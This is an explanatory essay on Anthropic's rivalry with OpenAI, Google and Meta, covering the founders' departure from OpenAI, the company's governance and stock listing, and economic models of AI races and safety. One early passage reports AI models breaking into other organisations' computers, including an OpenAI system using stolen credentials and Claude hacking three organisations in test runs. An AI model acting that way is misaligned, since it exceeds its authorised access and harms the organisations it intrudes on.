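# How Anthropic's rivalry with OpenAI, Google and Meta shapes AI safety practice

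## The companies and the split from OpenAI

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company that develops the Claude models. Seven former employees of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, founded it in 2021 as a safety-focused lab and gave reducing the risks of AI as a main reason for its existence. Its main rivals are OpenAI, Google and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Anthropic's leaders argue that a careful company among the strongest developers can move the others toward safer practices, an idea they call the "race to the top". Judging this argument requires knowing what these companies make, who funds and controls them, and why Anthropic's founders left OpenAI.

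### Models, weights and alignment

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from training rather than from rules a programmer wrote. In training, the developer feeds the program enormous amounts of text, code and images, has it predict what comes next, and slightly adjusts billions of internal numbers after each error. Later rounds reward answers that people or other models judge to be good. The final numbers are called the model weights. Anyone who has them can run and alter the model, so every developer has to decide who gets a copy. In a closed release, the weights stay private and customers use the model through the developer's or a partner's service. In an open-weights release, anyone can download the weights.

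A frontier model is among the most capable AI models built so far, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. Training one takes warehouses full of specialised chips, so much of this history is about how the companies raised the money to pay for them.

Alignment means making a model act as its developers and users intend, within ethical limits. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* defines it more simply as getting AI systems to do what humans request. The ethical limits are needed because a perfectly obedient model would also help a poisoner. Safeguards are measures to stop people from misusing or stealing a model, such as refusals, filters, monitoring and security around the weights. None of the four companies has mastered alignment or safeguards. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists incidents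 from 2026 in which models from all four broke into other organisations' computers. An OpenAI system got into the start-up Hugging Face using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations.

### OpenAI as a counterweight to Google

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014, and for some years looked far ahead of everyone else. That worried Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who was then running the start-up investor Y Combinator. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that if someone was going to build advanced AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email became public years later in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In December 2015 Musk and Altman, with the programmer Greg Brockman, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and others, announced OpenAI. It was a nonprofit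 with a billion dollars in pledges, and its founders said it would not need to earn a return.

Anthropic was the second lab, after OpenAI, to grow out of distrust of whoever was in the lead. Both times, the founders responded by starting another competitor. *The Clause That Can't Fire* (Herbst, 2026) traces the labs' present inability to stop to how each of them began, and that explanation has some merit for OpenAI and Anthropic.

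OpenAI's founders saw the danger of a race. In its April 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did. The Charter defined artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI suggested a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger and left the details to case-by-case agreements. It would also decide for itself whether a rival was safety-conscious enough to deserve the help. A company has to do little to keep such a promise until a rival pulls ahead, and by then it has investors and customers who would like it to keep competing.

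In March 2019, according to Neuron Makers' *The Schism*, OpenAI set up OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit. Investors in the company could earn a return up to a limit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, then invested another $10 billion in 2023, according to ai-suka's *OpenAI-Microsoft* (2026). Fear of Google also played a part. Internal emails described by AIChief show that Kevin Scott, a senior Microsoft executive, first dismissed the AI work at OpenAI and DeepMind as a contest in game-playing stunts, but worried that Microsoft was falling behind once OpenAI turned to language.

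### The departures of 2020 and 2021

Dario Amodei, a biophysicist by training, joined OpenAI from Google in 2016. He rose to vice president of research and led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that preceded ChatGPT. His sister Daniela joined later and managed technical teams. Most of what outsiders know about how they came to leave comes from two long pieces of reporting from 2026. Keach Hagey and Berber Jin wrote one for the *Wall Street Journal*, and To Vima republished it. Kevin Roose of *The Atlantic*, who interviewed more than 150 people, wrote the other. 龙 summarised Roose's piece for Chinese readers in *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*.

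By Roose's account, Amodei nearly gave up in 2019 and considered moving to DeepMind. Jared Kaplan, a physics professor who led research on how models improve with scale, suggested taking everyone who cared about safety and starting a company. In late 2020 the group presented Altman with terms for staying, and hired lawyers when he rejected them. The exit agreement let them take some internal research documents and recruit OpenAI staff for a few weeks, after which they had to stop recruiting its staff for a year. Both sides also promised not to disparage each other in public, which probably helps explain why so little about the split became known for so long.

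Amodei told a staff video meeting in December 2020 that he and six others were resigning to start an organisation devoted to AI safety. OpenAI cut off their accounts before the meeting was over. More colleagues followed within weeks, so press counts differ depending on whether they cover the seven founders or all of the roughly dozen people who left. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) recounts that the new company quickly raised hundreds of millions of dollars and launched Claude in early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT. Amodei had planned something much smaller. 龙 writes that his founding vision in 2021 was a research lab of about 50 people, and that he expected AGI to cost around $10 billion.

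### Why they left

The founders told Vox that they split from OpenAI because they wanted a company that put safety first from the ground up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a plan to lower the risk from the whole industry's models, not just his own company's. He spoke more bluntly in a June 2026 Bloomberg interview, reported in Mint's *'Why argue with someone you don't trust?'*, saying he saw no point in arguing with people whose vision he did not share and whom he did not trust.

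OpenAI has said much less. In December 2020 it announced that Amodei and a handful of colleagues were planning a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research, and it wished them well. It declined to comment to Vox in 2023. Mint reports that Altman complained on a podcast in April 2026 that the way Anthropic talks about OpenAI "doesn't help", but his complaint was about the rivalry and didn't explain why anyone left.

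The two sides flatly contradict each other about what insiders called the Countries Plan, which Brockman and Sutskever worked on in 2017, when OpenAI was about to lose Musk's money. Five people who knew of the plan told Roose that OpenAI would auction rights to its future AGI among governments, including those of the great powers. The reasoning was that states would seize such a technology sooner or later, so OpenAI might as well sell it and fund the research. According to the *Journal*, the intended buyers were the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, and the idea came from a presentation by an ethics adviser Amodei had hired. Amodei thought the plan was close to treason and considered quitting. In December 2017 he emailed colleagues that it would feed an arms race and destroy OpenAI's moral legitimacy. OpenAI's spokesperson told *The Atlantic* that the company had briefly considered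 becoming an international project but had never considered selling AGI to any country. Amodei's email makes that denial hard to accept as it stands, though what he heard as a plan may have been only a few weeks of speculative talk to others.

Accounts differ on whether the Microsoft deal caused the split. Neuron Makers dates the whole grievance to the restructuring of 2019, and 龙 summarises Amodei's objection as being that commercialisation betrayed OpenAI's founding purpose. But Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that it was false to say he had left over the Microsoft deal or over commercialisation as such. He said he had helped to commercialise GPT-3 himself, and that the disagreement was about how to do it. The best evidence about that disagreement concerns OpenAI's Charter. Amodei wanted OpenAI to remain bound by the Charter's promise to assist a safer rival after the deal.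 An acquisition was the most likely way to carry out that promise, so he insisted that Microsoft should have no veto over one. Altman reported that Microsoft would not agree. Amodei came to believe that Altman had either conceded the point or never raised it, and had lied to him about it, though no one outside those conversations can say whether he was right.

OpenAI's leaders also had more personal quarrels. Dario Amodei kept Brockman off the language-model project, and Daniela Amodei, who was co-leading it, offered to step down rather than let him on. Dario resented hearing that Altman and Brockman were to meet Barack Obama without him. Altman promised Dario that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge, and told Brockman and Sutskever that they could fire Altman if he did a bad job. Altman later accused the Amodeis of organising complaints against him to the board. When they summoned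 the executive he had named as his source, she knew nothing about it. By the spring of 2020 the leaders were fighting over the wording of peer reviews. Former colleagues told Roose that Dario could end almost any argument by invoking safety, which infuriated people outside his circle. OpenAI staff privately call the siblings power-hungry virtue signallers.

The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach* concludes from the *Journal*'s reporting that there is plenty of support for safety as a reason for the split, but that slights and power struggles were also involved. That seems about right, though the safety explanation is perhaps better documented. The 2017 email predates the quarrels over credit for GPT-2 and GPT-3. But Amodei's terms for staying involved both safety and power. He wanted the safety team to have a veto over product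 launches, which is a safety measure and also a great deal of power. He also wanted to report directly to the board and never to work with Brockman again.

These accounts deserve some caution because most of the people who talked to the reporters have worked at one company or the other, and they spoke while both were preparing to sell shares to the public. The Decoder also notes that an investigation cleared Altman of the accusations of dishonesty that surrounded his brief removal in 2023.

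To Vima describes a memo that Amodei wrote in his last weeks at OpenAI. In it, he distinguished "market" companies, which hope to do good by selling useful products, from "public-good" companies, which do safety research and deal with the dangers. He classed OpenAI as a market company and wrote that the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market.

### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Only shareholders can sue to enforce that balance, so the legal form does more to permit restraint than to require it.

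The company added a second layer in 2023, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic can elect and remove a majority of the board. They cannot dismiss Amodei directly, but would have to install directors willing to do it. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* puts the intended number of trustees at five, with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Anthropic announced on its website that one recent appointee is Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve.

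A third layer became public in the autumn of 2026. Reuters saw an early copy of the company's share-sale prospectus in September, The Straits Times carried its report as *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, and the full prospectus followed in October. The seven founders jointly hold a single share that brings them no income but carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, however many other shares the company issues. They decide by majority among themselves, so four people can settle most questions that reach the shareholders.

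| Class of share | Holder | What it carries |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One vote each, 49.9% of the general vote in total; a claim on profits |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on limited matters only |
| F | The founders' company | 50.1% of the general vote |
| N | Business partners such as Google and Amazon | A claim on profits, no general vote |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election of a majority of the board |

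It is doubtful that the trust could do much against the founders. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule it. He expects the founders to run the company more or less indefinitely, with the trust taking over only once enough of them have left, and he thinks the trust looks like a sound governance body but not an AI safety body. OpenAI's history gives this doubt some support. Its nonprofit board had full legal power to fire Altman and did so in November 2023, but he returned within days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. The trust arrangement shields Anthropic from outside shareholders who might want faster releases, but it offers much weaker protection if the founders themselves change their minds.

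### The stock market debut

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, which made it the first frontier AI company to list. It priced them at $83, and they opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17. Press valuations range from $1.3 trillion to $2 trillion, mostly because some count only outstanding shares and others add shares that employees and noteholders can still claim. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) puts the company's value at the first day's close at $1.3 trillion by the first count and $1.8 trillion by the second. A private placement raised another $26 billion from buyers including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The founders together own about 10%, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, and The Straits Times reports that they have pledged 80% of their equity to charity.

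The listing also showed how far Anthropic depends on companies it competes with. Google agreed in October 2023 to invest $2 billion, a month after Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion, according to Fortune (2024). The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) puts the company's computing commitments at nearly $900 billion. Anthropic owes Google's cloud business $111 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, according to prospectus figures relayed by thezvi. Google therefore benefits when Anthropic does well, although its special shares give it no general vote. Anthropic also needs enough revenue to meet its commitments, and it is hard to see how it could do that and stay at 25% of the market.

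OpenAI is also preparing to go public, slightly behind Anthropic. ARY News' *OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced a confidential filing with US regulators on 1 June 2026 and that OpenAI followed a week later. The Paypers expects OpenAI to list in 2027 at the earliest and puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at $50 billion. OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, controlled by the original nonprofit, so this legal form no longer distinguishes Anthropic from OpenAI.

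### Google DeepMind, Meta and the later breakaways

Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group in 2023 to form Google DeepMind. The laboratory does not need to raise money from investors because its parent company, Alphabet, funds it with revenue from advertising and cloud computing. Its main models, the Gemini series, are closed and available through Google's products and cloud service. Google also publishes the weights of Gemma, a family of smaller models.

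Meta likewise funds its AI with advertising revenue, and Mark Zuckerberg controls more than half of its votes with less than 15% of its shares. Meta sells little AI directly, so giving models away did not threaten its main income. Starting in 2023, its Llama series made it the best-known American publisher of open weights.

People who left OpenAI have continued to found rival companies. Sutskever left in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which planned to build no products until it could build a safe system far more capable than people. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, started Thinking Machines, and Fortune (2025) reports that she hired from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the chatbot company Character AI before her firm had announced a name. One recruit was John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had moved to Anthropic and stayed there for five months.

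## How competition can lower safety

Each group that left OpenAI added another competitor to the field. Whether that makes AI more dangerous depends on what the companies compete over and who bears the consequences when a model causes harm.

A race to the bottom is competition in which each company cuts safety because its rivals might, leaving all of them less safe than they would choose together. Each company would accept slower and more careful work if it could count on the others to do the same. The term doesn't cover a company that skips a test because it considers the test useless, or one that would have skipped it even without rivals.

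Competition can push an AI company to make its products more reliable while it still neglects the worst risks. A bank buying a chatbot would notice if it leaked account details and would bear the losses, so a developer can win the bank's business by testing more thoroughly than its rivals. That incentive is much weaker when a model helps a stranger design a weapon, because the victims are not customers and may never learn which model helped. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) classes this as a market failure. Companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and a company that holds a model back for extra testing may lose market share to a less careful rival.

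Competition can make companies either rush or delay the deployment of AI. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study when firms deploy AI whose safety is uncertain. If moving first brings a large advantage, firms deploy too early, and this is more likely when their technologies are similar. But a firm may also wait and let its rivals bear the burden of discovering the dangers. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that a race between the United States and China could also weaken both safety practices and their regulation.

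### A race with one winner

The standard formal model of the problem comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman), written in 2013, before OpenAI existed, and published in a journal in 2016. In the model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

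A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is enmity, or how much the team dislikes a rival's safe win. A team with enmity 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with enmity 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. The leader picks safety s. To overtake, the second team has to cut its own safety to just under s − Δ, so overtaking is worth about s − Δ to it. If it stays behind, the leader's AI turns out safe with probability s and the second team then gets 1 − e, so staying behind is worth s(1 − e). Overtaking pays only if

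s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader therefore sets its safety level at Δ/e, its lead divided by enmity, up to the maximum of 1. If it were any more careful, the second team would have a reason to cut corners and overtake it. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses safety of 0.2 and runs an 80% risk of disaster. With the same lead and enmity of 0.5, it chooses safety of 0.4, and the risk falls to 60%.

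A new entrant raises the risk by shrinking the lead. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best team and the second best is one third with two teams and one quarter with three. At enmity 1, the leader's safety equals its lead, so the expected risk rises from 67% to 75% when the third team joins. At enmity 0.5, safety is twice the lead until the lead reaches 0.5, where safety is complete. The expected risk with three teams is then about 53%.

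Three teams at enmity 0.5 are thus safer than two teams at enmity 1. In principle, an entrant could lower the risk by making the others less hostile to one another. It is hard to imagine Anthropic doing this, given the quarrels that led to its founding, though Amodei and Altman would presumably each still prefer the other's safe AI to a catastrophe.

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when the teams know less. With capabilities between 0 and 1, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

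| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 33% | 63% | 53% |

"Racing to the Precipice", a paper that models a race to build AI, reports the surprising result that the race is always safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Such teams have only a general reason to reduce their precautions a little, whereas a leader that can see a rival close behind knows it has to cut safety to stay ahead.

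These percentages depend heavily on the example's assumption that capability has the same range as safety, so that a team that drops all its precautions gains as much as the most talented team gains from its talent. If capability ranged from 0 to 4 instead, the risk with two teams at enmity 1 would fall from 67% to 23%. Nobody has measured which range is closer to the AI industry. A company that already has a huge number of chips may gain rather little from skipping a few weeks of testing compared with owning more chips.

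The model also leaves out most of what Anthropic's argument relies on. In the model, safety work only holds a team back. It doesn't win customers, satisfy regulators or produce findings that rivals could copy. Teams cannot raise money to become more capable. Each team chooses only once, so none can respond to a rival's restraint or recklessness. The model shows that teams can race to the bottom even when they all want to avoid disaster, but it can't show whether one careful team could reverse that race.

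### More competitors and bigger prizes

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed, which raises a firm's chance of reaching artificial general intelligence first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" but delays arrival. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk rises.

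There is also a critical number of firms above which the arrival of AGI changes from an expected gain for each firm to an expected loss, yet the firms race anyway. Dziuda told the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. Altman's 2015 argument for starting OpenAI, that someone was going to build advanced AI anyway, has much the same structure.

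The critical number also matters for policy because it affects whether giving every firm more resources raises or lowers the risk. More resources always bring AGI sooner, but in a market with few firms they can also reduce the risk, because some of the extra resources go into safety, while in a crowded market they increase it. A government that simply limits computing power could therefore make a two-company race more dangerous.

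One of their results is encouraging for a safety-focused lab. If a firm can credibly commit to slower and safer development, its competitors should slow down as well, and everyone may end up better off. Such a commitment is difficult to make because rivals have to believe the firm will keep its word even when it would benefit from breaking it.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) is less hopeful about what one firm can do. Gan models three labs through a "takeoff period", from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab reserves 5% of its computing power for safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between capability research and serving customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. If they survive, one lab wins a commercial prize,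 and a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival to it by 2.5.

Each lab goes faster than the group would like because it counts the danger to its own business but not to the others', and because it wants the prize. The group has no reason to hurry for the prize, since one of the labs will win it at any speed. Gan measures the difference by the smallest reduction in cumulative hazard, the total danger over the whole takeoff, that would persuade a lab to accept a month's delay. Under a common rule, a reduction of 0.25% is enough. A racing lab requires about 8.3%, made up of 0.25% for the ordinary downside of waiting, 0.5% because it ignores the danger to others, and 7.5% because of the prize.

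| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the pull of the prize so that three racing labs would spend 50% on capability research. The gap between racing and the common rule is more informative, but it shrinks as the assumed danger falls. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the common rule lowers it to about 4%, a gain of 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the chance under racing is below about 12%, no prize is strong enough to make labs settle on the assumed 50% for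 capability research. The median estimates in the surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites are only 5% to 10%. Those surveys didn't ask about an all-out takeoff, which should be more dangerous than AI in general, but they suggest that the 75% baseline is at the pessimistic end.

Subject to that caution, Gan's figures for a lab that slows down alone are useful. If one of the three labs cuts its capability research to 0.06%, the level under the common rule, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. Gan stresses that this reduction is only 27% of what the common rule achieves. An 18-point reduction from one company's decision is still large, but the company has to give up almost all its capability research to achieve it. If it cuts that research only to 10%, the risk falls to 68%.

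When a lab restrains itself slightly, its rivals slow down if the prize is large compared with the value they keep without it, and speed up if the prize is small. For three labs, the threshold is a prize three times that value. This is also Gan's baseline, so rivals could respond either way, and the optimistic result of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues may not hold in a race with different rewards.

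More safety research also lowers the risk less than one might hope. If all three labs raise the share of computing power they devote to safety from 5% to 25%, they respond by putting all the rest into capability research, and the risk falls only from 75% to 54%. Under a common rule, the same safety effort would leave a risk of 4%. Gan concludes that the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but no speed limit, would not slow the race. This is also a problem for the race to the top, because rivals could copy all of a careful company's safety practices and use part of the added protection as a reason to go faster.

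In Gan's model, the race would end if all labs immediately published all their capability findings. None could get ahead, and each would slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan says real publication falls well short of this, because labs release findings late and keep some private.

### When companies can watch each other

The companies in these three models choose a course once and keep to it, while real companies watch each other and adjust. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. If both men meant it, their companies closely fit the definition of a race to the bottom, because each is going faster than it would choose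 to if the others slowed down.

In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) examine why coordination is hard. In their model, two firms advance at the same speed until they stop, and stopping is final. Every advance at the frontier risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where it would stop if its rival's technology stood still. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and stop too. If each firm learns too slowly that the other has stopped, both may keep advancing until disaster strikes.

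Trust also matters, meaning here each firm's belief that its rival is rational and not the kind of company that never stops. With little trust, the firms always race to ruin. With a moderate amount, they may either stop at once or race to ruin. In the moderate case, faster news can do harm at first, because it tempts each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. Amodei's distrust of OpenAI's leaders is different, but a company that doubts its rival's word will probably also doubt that the rival would stop.

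In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let the firms slow down and speed up again. A "safety threshold" represents the state of alignment research and of the institutions that deal with AI. It rises at a steady rate g, which is lower than the firms' top speed of 1. Disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's capability passes the threshold. Each firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β.

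What happens depends on how dangerous racing is, which they express as a single hazard rate:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain pacing, meaning deliberately slower progress that lets safety keep up. This figure is the extra profit growth that both firms get by racing together.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not. This figure is the profit growth that one firm gives up by slowing down alone.
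- Between the two, the firms may end up either pacing or racing.

In one of their examples, g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, so the cut-offs are 0.5 and 1. The hazard is 0.9. If the firms start level at the safety threshold, pacing together is worth 0.40 to each firm, measured against its starting profit, and racing together is worth about 0.345, so both would rather pace. But a leader that slows down for a while, against a rival that never will, gets only 0.340, so it races too, and neither firm can end the race alone.

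In the low-hazard case, the two firms earn more by racing than by pacing, so better coordination between them would not make them safer. They are less safe than the public might want because, in the model, they lose only their profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that cared about the wider losses would find it easier to pace.

Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. Developers have more capable models internally than they have released, so a firm can speed up without its rival noticing until the new model comes out. By then the firm has a lead that the rival cannot erase. At intermediate hazards, pacing may survive only if the delay before the rival notices is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing access inside a developer, could shorten this delay.

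The two models give companies different uses for what they learn, which explains why this result seems to contradict the earlier finding that ignorance is safest. A team that chooses only once can use information about a rival to work out how much safety it must sacrifice, while a firm that keeps choosing can use it to check that the rival is holding back. Repeated choice looks more like the AI industry, where companies release models every few months and can change their plans between releases. Fudenberg and Koh still leave out an important possibility, that a company could speed up alignment research. This would help in their model, but the safety threshold rises at the same rate whatever the firms do.

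### People in a simulated race

Formal models assume that companies calculate correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave. They recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies developing a technology. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe. Choosing Safe moved a player forward one step, and choosing Unsafe moved them one and a half steps. Each player earned 1 if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

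The player who had moved further won 100 units, or the two split the prize if they tied. But anyone who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60% or 90%, a pair who always chose Unsafe could expect to do worse than a pair who always chose Safe, so those versions resemble a race to the bottom. With a maximum of 10%, Unsafe was close to being simply the better choice.

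The experiment did not support the predictions it was designed to test. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance a prediction that people would play Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no difference. Contrary to their expectations, people's general appetite for risk also didn't predict their choices.

In analyses run afterwards on 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, the best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the opponent's previous move. When the race was level and a participant had just played Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe (log-odds coefficient 0.64, p = 0.001). Participants who played Unsafe in the first round also tended to do so later.

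The evidence for the effect in the title is weaker. When both players had just played Safe, each step of lead cut the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter (a coefficient of −0.296, p = 0.048). Without adjusting for first-round choices, the effect was smaller and not statistically significant (−0.238, p = 0.113). For a participant who had just played Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the coefficients imply that a lead made another Unsafe choice slightly more likely. The title's "drives" is too strong, and Fernández Domingos and Han caution that the figures are associations and do not isolate cause and effect.

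The copying result deserves more attention than the one about falling behind, partly because it works in both directions. Participants whose opponent had played Safe were more likely to switch to Safe. This is a small piece of evidence for the race to the top, since it suggests that restraint can spread as well as recklessness. Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population of players with simple strategies. In their reference simulation, always choosing Unsafe worked best when the maximum risk was 10%. When it was 90%, the most successful strategy was to start with Safe and then copy the opponent.

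This game differs greatly from the situation of a frontier developer. The players were anonymous, almost half were from South Africa, and their races lasted about nine rounds. They could see their opponent's every move, which no AI company can. Their setbacks also hurt only themselves, whereas the main worry about AI is harm to everyone else. People who take risks with their own winnings might be either more careful or less careful with other people's lives.

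### Pressure on testing

Competition lowers safety most directly by leaving companies less time to test their systems. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls races a "risk amplifier" because they push developers to deploy systems before testing them adequately. Developers have responded in part by adopting some shared safety measures, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds limited evidence on how well such voluntary measures work over the long term.

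Grey and Segerie report that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gave seven developers poor grades in the summer of 2025 for their plans to manage extreme risks from AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Anthropic got the highest grade, a D. Google DeepMind got a D−, and Meta and Elon Musk's xAI each got an F.

Competition may explain some of this, but a low grade doesn't show what caused it. Grey and Segerie list corporate indifference as a separate amplifier, and a company with no rivals might also put off planning for dangers it considers remote. Meta had advertising revenue, so it was under less commercial pressure than a start-up that depends on its models for income. It still got an F, which is some reason to doubt that rivalry is the whole explanation.

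## The case for a safety-focused lab at the frontier

Anthropic's leaders agree that competition pushes AI companies to cut safety. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei calls the race to the bottom "very real" and presents his company's strategy as a way to counteract it. Much of the reasoning goes back to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), a long statement of strategy that the company published when Claude was new. Neither document numbers its steps, but together they contain an argument with five premises:

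1. Someone will build powerful AI whether or not the careful company takes part.
2. Some important safety research needs frontier models.
3. A careful company that succeeds changes what other companies do.
4. It stays more careful than its rivals under commercial pressure.
5. These gains outweigh any danger it adds by speeding up the field.

If all five claims are true, the world is safer with Anthropic than without it, which is the standard Amodei sets. Even if the first four are true, Anthropic could still do harm by speeding up everyone's development of dangerous systems more than it makes those systems safer.

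In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes "powerful AI" as a system that can do anything a person can do through a computer, more skillfully than the most capable humans. It can also work alone on a task for weeks, asking for clarification when needed.

In 2023 Anthropic said it did not know how hard it would be to align advanced AI, and it described three cases. If existing techniques are nearly enough, catastrophe is unlikely whoever builds the AI, and the company makes little difference to that risk. If alignment takes a large scientific effort, Anthropic hopes to find safe training methods and spread them. If alignment is close to impossible, the company's job is to gather evidence of that and warn others. The argument for a careful company is strongest in the second case, where good work can change the outcome.

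Amodei expects the company to influence others in several ways. Rivals can copy the safety techniques it publishes, responsible practices attract talented people, and detailed public analyses of risk help outsiders oversee the industry. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices made them choose it, and writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This fills a gap that Andy Matuschak found in the earlier statement. He complained in his notes on it, *Anthropic*, that it did not discuss whether or why other labs would pay attention to the company's safety work.

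### Leading and winning

A company can influence its rivals without beating them. Amodei writes that the race to the top is not a contest to finish safe AI before someone else finishes an unsafe version. He is rejecting the view that one system will determine the future and that the most careful company should therefore build it. A company that wants to influence others has to be good enough for customers, recruits and legislators to take it seriously, while one that wants to win has to move as fast as its fastest rival.

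People confuse the two claims because being ahead helps with both. Amodei thinks the race to the top works better for the leading company, though he adds in a footnote that it still works for other companies. He also concedes that being ahead accelerates the field.

Critics often quote a much blunter remark, that "you can't do safety from second place". It appears in a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI. The blogger Zvi gives the list in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Calvin attributes the remark to Anthropic and dates it to the aftermath of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but names no speaker. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that Calvin was unhappy with Anthropic's defence of a leaked draft AI safety bill. He wrote on 19 October that the company was still not engaging with the heart of the issue.

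The accord was a one-page voluntary pact on audits and oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it and that Amodei called it only "a start". Outside the White House that day, Amodei repeated the president's line that "whoever wins AI, wins" and said that the companies and the president together could "win safe", according to NDTV Profit's *'Incredible Benefits' To 'Real Risks'* (2026). These comments are milder than the remark on Calvin's list, but they still describe AI as a contest to be won.

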